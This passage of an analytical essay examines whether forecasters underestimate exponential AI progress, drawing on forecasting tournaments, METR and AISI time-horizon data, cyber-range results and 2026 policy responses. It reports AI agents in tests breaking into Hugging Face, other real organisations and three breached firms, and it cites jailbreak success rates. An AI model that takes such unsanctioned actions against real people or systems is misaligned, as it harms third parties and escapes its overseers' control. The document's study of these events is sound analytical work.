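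Some forecasters started from old figures. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters, who had strong records on other subjects, at first put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had not noticed that the record was already 50%. This is the same mistake as forgetting the reporting lag in an epidemic. Even attentive outsiders learn of results late, because companies know their own results first. According to a comment under Steinhardt's post, one contestant withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

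The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran that tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results, including the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, they had given 2.3% and 8.6%.

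But forecasters in the tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. If forecasters habitually underestimated growth, these forecasts should have been too low as well.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar mix. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Prieto found no bias overall. Metaculus forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Computing power is a standard example of exponential growth in AI, so exponential growth bias would lead forecasters to underestimate it.

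### The monthly panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. One wave, in November and December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

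GPT-5.2 reached a five-year forecast within weeks, but the test was very small. According to a comment below the institute's post, it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The institute still concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and a forecast of about five problems by 2030 was certainly too low.

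The panel's longer forecasts are harder to judge. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, it came 14 years before the forecast's date, but there was no trend in solved prize problems to misread.

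### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, in 2027. It included many figures that others could check later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, compared the figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the story described. At that pace, the events in the story would take about one and a half times as long.

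The authors got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power. Individual results varied widely. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally shown, which contained an error.

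*AI 2027* was not purely a forecast either. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave up some plausibility to include more detail. But he adds that the story's timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The story is therefore at least partly an overestimate by people who take exponential growth very seriously.

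They have since pushed their dates back, during 2025, and then brought some forward. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his dates from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is his estimate of when an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI to program. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development.

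That calculation relies on METR's guess, in its report on Anthropic, that AI caused about 80% of the company's acceleration. Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to the scenario, which he thinks greatly overstates the length of the research tasks AI can do. METR and Naam could both be right, since AI might speed up research by doing many short tasks.

If exponential growth bias were the main problem, forecasters would keep having to move their dates earlier, and many have. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that Metaculus dates for general AI, under both a weak and a strong definition, have moved from about 50 years away to about five. They also describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved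 13 years earlier within a year. But they warn that wording alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, and that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to check anyone's record. Forecasters also move dates earlier for good reasons, such as learning something new.

### Telling a bias from a bet

A forecast below the trend shows exponential growth bias only if the forecaster expected the trend to continue and still projected too low a figure. Others give a low number because, like Ge and colleagues, they expect growth to slow. To tell the two apart, we need to know the forecaster's starting figure and expected growth rate.

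Revenue is a better test of forecasts than benchmark scores because it has no ceiling at 100%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

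Part of this error came from old data. The survey's organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the December figure, so the outdated starting figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error.

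Many forecasters who explained their answers said they had multiplied revenue by two or three, in line with past growth. They accounted for compounding but used too small a factor. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants in 1975 also did this, but they were shown a series that grew at a constant rate. The revenue forecasters had to guess whether an unusually fast rate would last, and growth then sped up.

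Cotra is the clearest case of someone who accepted the trend and still forecast too little progress. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she extrapolated the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Her arithmetic was sound but, if METR's noisy estimate was right, she had underestimated the growth rate.

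She made ten other forecasts that month about specific feats. By August, AI was reaching them 30–50% faster than she had expected, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead, with perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, but nobody had yet seen an AI organise a wedding. She scored the forecasts with help from two AI models, and acknowledges that many tasks on her list are easy to specify, which favours AI.

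A small prediction market happened to come close to separating the two explanations, poor compounding and doubt about the growth rate. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), people bet play money on ranges of hours, and the description gave the doubling times that matched the main boundaries, such as seven months for eight hours. Traders didn't need to compound anything, but they still gave a 44% chance to less than eight hours and only 15% to 16 hours or more, the range in which METR later put Claude Mythos Preview. Their low answers must have reflected doubts about the rate. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the year's best figure at about 20 hours, close to the long-run trend.

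### Eight-hour tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

Two different kinds of reasoning could produce that forecast. A person who expected the horizon to double every seven months, METR's original estimate, would get 3.4 hours by compounding correctly. A person who expected it to double every 131 days would also get 3.4 hours if they added the latest month's rise for each remaining month instead of compounding. Compounding at the faster rate gives 5.8 hours.

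The panel also forecast when AI would reach eight hours. The table compares those dates with two projections based on each group's forecast for 2026. One uses a constant doubling time, and the other adds the same number of hours every month.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, same doubling time | Eight hours, straight line | Forecast date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
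| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits a straight line, as expected from exponential growth bias, though a belief in a moderate slowdown would give the same date. The experts and the public chose dates even later than a straight line gives, which linear projection can't explain. They must have expected growth to slow sharply, doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Within each group, the median answers to the two questions may also come from different people.

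On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast for the whole year and close to the experts' forecast. The survey's starting figure of 1.5 hours was therefore out of date before the survey closed.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a major weakness of their earlier method is that people disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon should grow. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can shift forecast dates dramatically. He also thinks many forecasters who shortened their timelines in November were reacting months late to evidence they already had.

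### What an experiment would need to measure

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people for both a growth rate and a forecast. Researchers would show participants METR's time horizons, check that they knew the date of the latest figure, and ask how fast they expected the horizon to double from then on, then what it would be a year later. Starting from 1.5 hours, a person who expects doubling every seven months should answer about five hours, and a person who expects doubling every four months should answer 12 hours. An answer of five hours would be consistent for the first person but would suggest bias in the second.

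Some participants should see the same numbers labelled as something else, such as bacteria in a dish. If they gave higher forecasts than those who saw the AI label, the difference would measure scepticism about AI rather than trouble with compounding. Others could estimate one doubling at a time, as participants did in the third study by Lammers and colleagues. If this raised the forecasts of people who had already named a fast doubling time, it would be good evidence of the bias. To test whether the bias also slows reactions, the researchers would have to ask each group what it wanted governments to do, and preferably measure a choice that requires participants to give up money or time.

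## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the speed of the response

Hacking has the best growth measurements of any danger people expect from AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading AI models since 2023, has repeatedly estimated how fast their hacking ability doubles. With these estimates, the delays of 2026 can be measured in doublings, like the delay before the lockdown in spring 2020.

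### What AISI measures

AISI's method resembles METR's, but all its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, and it focuses on the 80% time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate gives a 2.8-fold increase and the second a 5.9-fold increase, so even someone who compounded the November rate correctly would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

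Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. The test has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Because the test has almost no tasks left that these models fail, a slowdown would now be as hard to detect as a speed-up, as with METR's chart.

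The token limit keeps results comparable over time but makes all the models look weaker than they are. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling time, so an attacker who uses more tokens may be well ahead of the published trend.

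### Zero Energy

AISI also builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, for models to break into. It spent five months on the hardest one so far, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

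Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released eleven weeks later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The failed prediction is less clear-cut than it sounds, because AISI had presumably made it about a harder test than the one the models took. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials.

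Small improvements in a model can also produce a sudden jump in its results on a test of this kind. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack with 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry, it finishes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure was therefore weak evidence that its successors would fail, much as a few confirmed cases in February 2020 were weak evidence of a small epidemic. AISI reduces this problem in The Last Ones by also counting how many steps each model completes.

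If hacking ability doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold in the five months AISI takes to build a test, so a range designed to be just beyond the best model's ability at the start may be too easy by the time it is finished.

### Task length and harm

Harm does not necessarily double when task length doubles. In Zero Energy, the models started inside the network, with their safeguards against hacking requests switched off and no security staff watching. A real attacker has to get into the network, evade any security staff, and obtain a model that will carry out hacking requests. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may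 be more secure than many real ones.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Models that can complete longer tasks could therefore lead to more successful attacks or fewer, depending on whether attackers or defenders use them better.

Reports of real attacks don't yet show which is happening. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. We can't calculate a growth rate from this list or tell whether the attackers would have failed without AI.

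How soon a new ability reaches attackers may matter more than the ability itself. Companies can refuse requests and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it has since estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. With a four-month doubling time, that gap gives defenders one to two doublings to prepare. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps.

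### Incidents and reactions

Incidents during tests of AI models, rather than attacks by criminals, prompted most of the reactions in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

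The three to four months between Anthropic's first incident and its disclosure resemble a reporting lag. That is almost one doubling time, so even a complete list of known incidents would reflect an earlier, weaker generation of models.

The companies responded within weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

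On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

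Binding rules take longer. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July 2026, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

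The table gives these delays in doublings. It includes a longer delay that starts on 18 December 2025, when the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's first public report on how fast AI was advancing.

| Delay | Length | Doublings at 4 months each | Doublings at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's announcement of a pause | 36 days | 0.3 | 0.15 |
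| Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay | 61 days | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hugging Face attack to the White House accord | 78 days | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hugging Face attack to the start of New York's law | 172 days | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| AISI's first public report to the start of New York's law | 379 days | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules to December 2027 | 16 months | 4 | 2 |

Measured in doublings, the companies reacted quickly. The week between the British advice of 16 March 2020 and the lockdown spanned 2.3 doublings if infections doubled every three days, while the events up to the White House accord took less than one. But the result depends on what counts as the first warning. New York had settled its law by April, before the Hugging Face attack, and chose a start date about nine months away, which is a wait of about two doublings.

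The EU's delay spans four doublings, a 16-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can do. This doesn't measure the harm the delay will do, because the postponed rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The delay is a loss for anyone who wanted those rules in force before AI could do much longer tasks, but the rules would not have stopped many hackers.

The responses also do less than a lockdown did. A lockdown made infections fall, whereas a two-week pause at one company sets that company back by about a ninth of a doubling and does not stop its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, three months after announcing its pause.

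### What the people involved said

Some of those responsible admit that they misjudged the speed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected, according to the Jakarta Post. Schrittwieser and the AI 2027 team, however, had expected very fast progress. AISI has best documented its own errors. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says that AI's hacking ability grew faster in 2026 than the institute had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts.

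AISI estimated the growth rate from past data while growth was speeding up, which produces low forecasts even when the arithmetic is correct. Its repeated errors in the same direction look like bias, but it had fitted an exponential curve, not a straight line. SAGE had also compounded correctly, but from a growth rate that was too low.

The reasons that politicians and company heads gave for not slowing down have little to do with expecting slow progress in AI. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reports in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He had just signed a document that the White House called an accord on "super intelligence", so he can hardly have expected AI to stay weak. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to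 ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to disagree with supporters of a slowdown more about who should decide on a delay than about how fast AI is improving.

Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, yet he asked for coordination instead of stopping. This is consistent with competition causing the delay, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Asking for coordination would also be convenient for a chief executive who didn't want to slow down. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first of his three steps, the evaluators, which wouldn't necessarily slow it much.

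Britain is the best test of whether better information brings faster action, because its government measures the growth of AI itself. When AISI's first report came out, the prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, called it the most robust public evidence from any government body of how quickly AI was advancing. Nearly nine months later, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no bill on the most advanced models. Burnham has since promised to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes for a global agreement. Ministers could reasonably think that a British law would have little effect on American models, which would be a reason for not legislating other than underestimating the growth of AI.

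Misjudged growth is a more likely cause of slow responses among ordinary organisations, because few of them follow AI closely. Engadget reports that the NCSC told them to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a one-year-old assessment is three doublings behind. The advice therefore corrects for old data, as allowing for the reporting lag does with COVID-19 figures. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

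But Haigh acknowledged that none of his practical advice was new. Organisations already knew they should fix weaknesses quickly and take old systems offline, but many had not done so when attacks were slower, probably to avoid cost and disruption. Some may act now that the danger seems closer.

### Thresholds set in advance

Governments and companies can avoid arguing about urgency during a crisis by deciding beforehand which measurements will trigger which actions, as New Zealand tried to do with its alert levels. AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. OpenAI, for example, grades its models' dangerous abilities, with "Critical" as the most serious level.

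When a company should start building safeguards depends on how fast AI abilities are growing. Suppose the safeguards take six months to build, and an ability becomes dangerous once models can complete tasks of a certain length. If task length doubles every four months, the company has to start when its models reach about 35% of that length. If it doubles every eight months, the company can wait until they reach 59%. AISI's estimated doubling time was shorter in February 2026 than in November 2025, so a threshold based on the November estimate would have been too late under the February one.

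OpenAI did have some warning. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3 Codex as "High" in hacking ability as a precaution. In August, when it could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, almost seven months, or 1.7 doublings, after the February decision.

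OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers two days after declaring it Critical, and restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and was also rated Critical, as well as "High" for its ability to improve AI itself, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Reaching the Critical threshold led to more safeguards, and the case for release depends on how well they work.

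In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would still succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

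Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, dropped that promise, and the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition makes a pause least likely when companies are close together, which is also when each has most reason to hurry. Anthropic nevertheless paused some training in August, after its own models had broken into other organisations.
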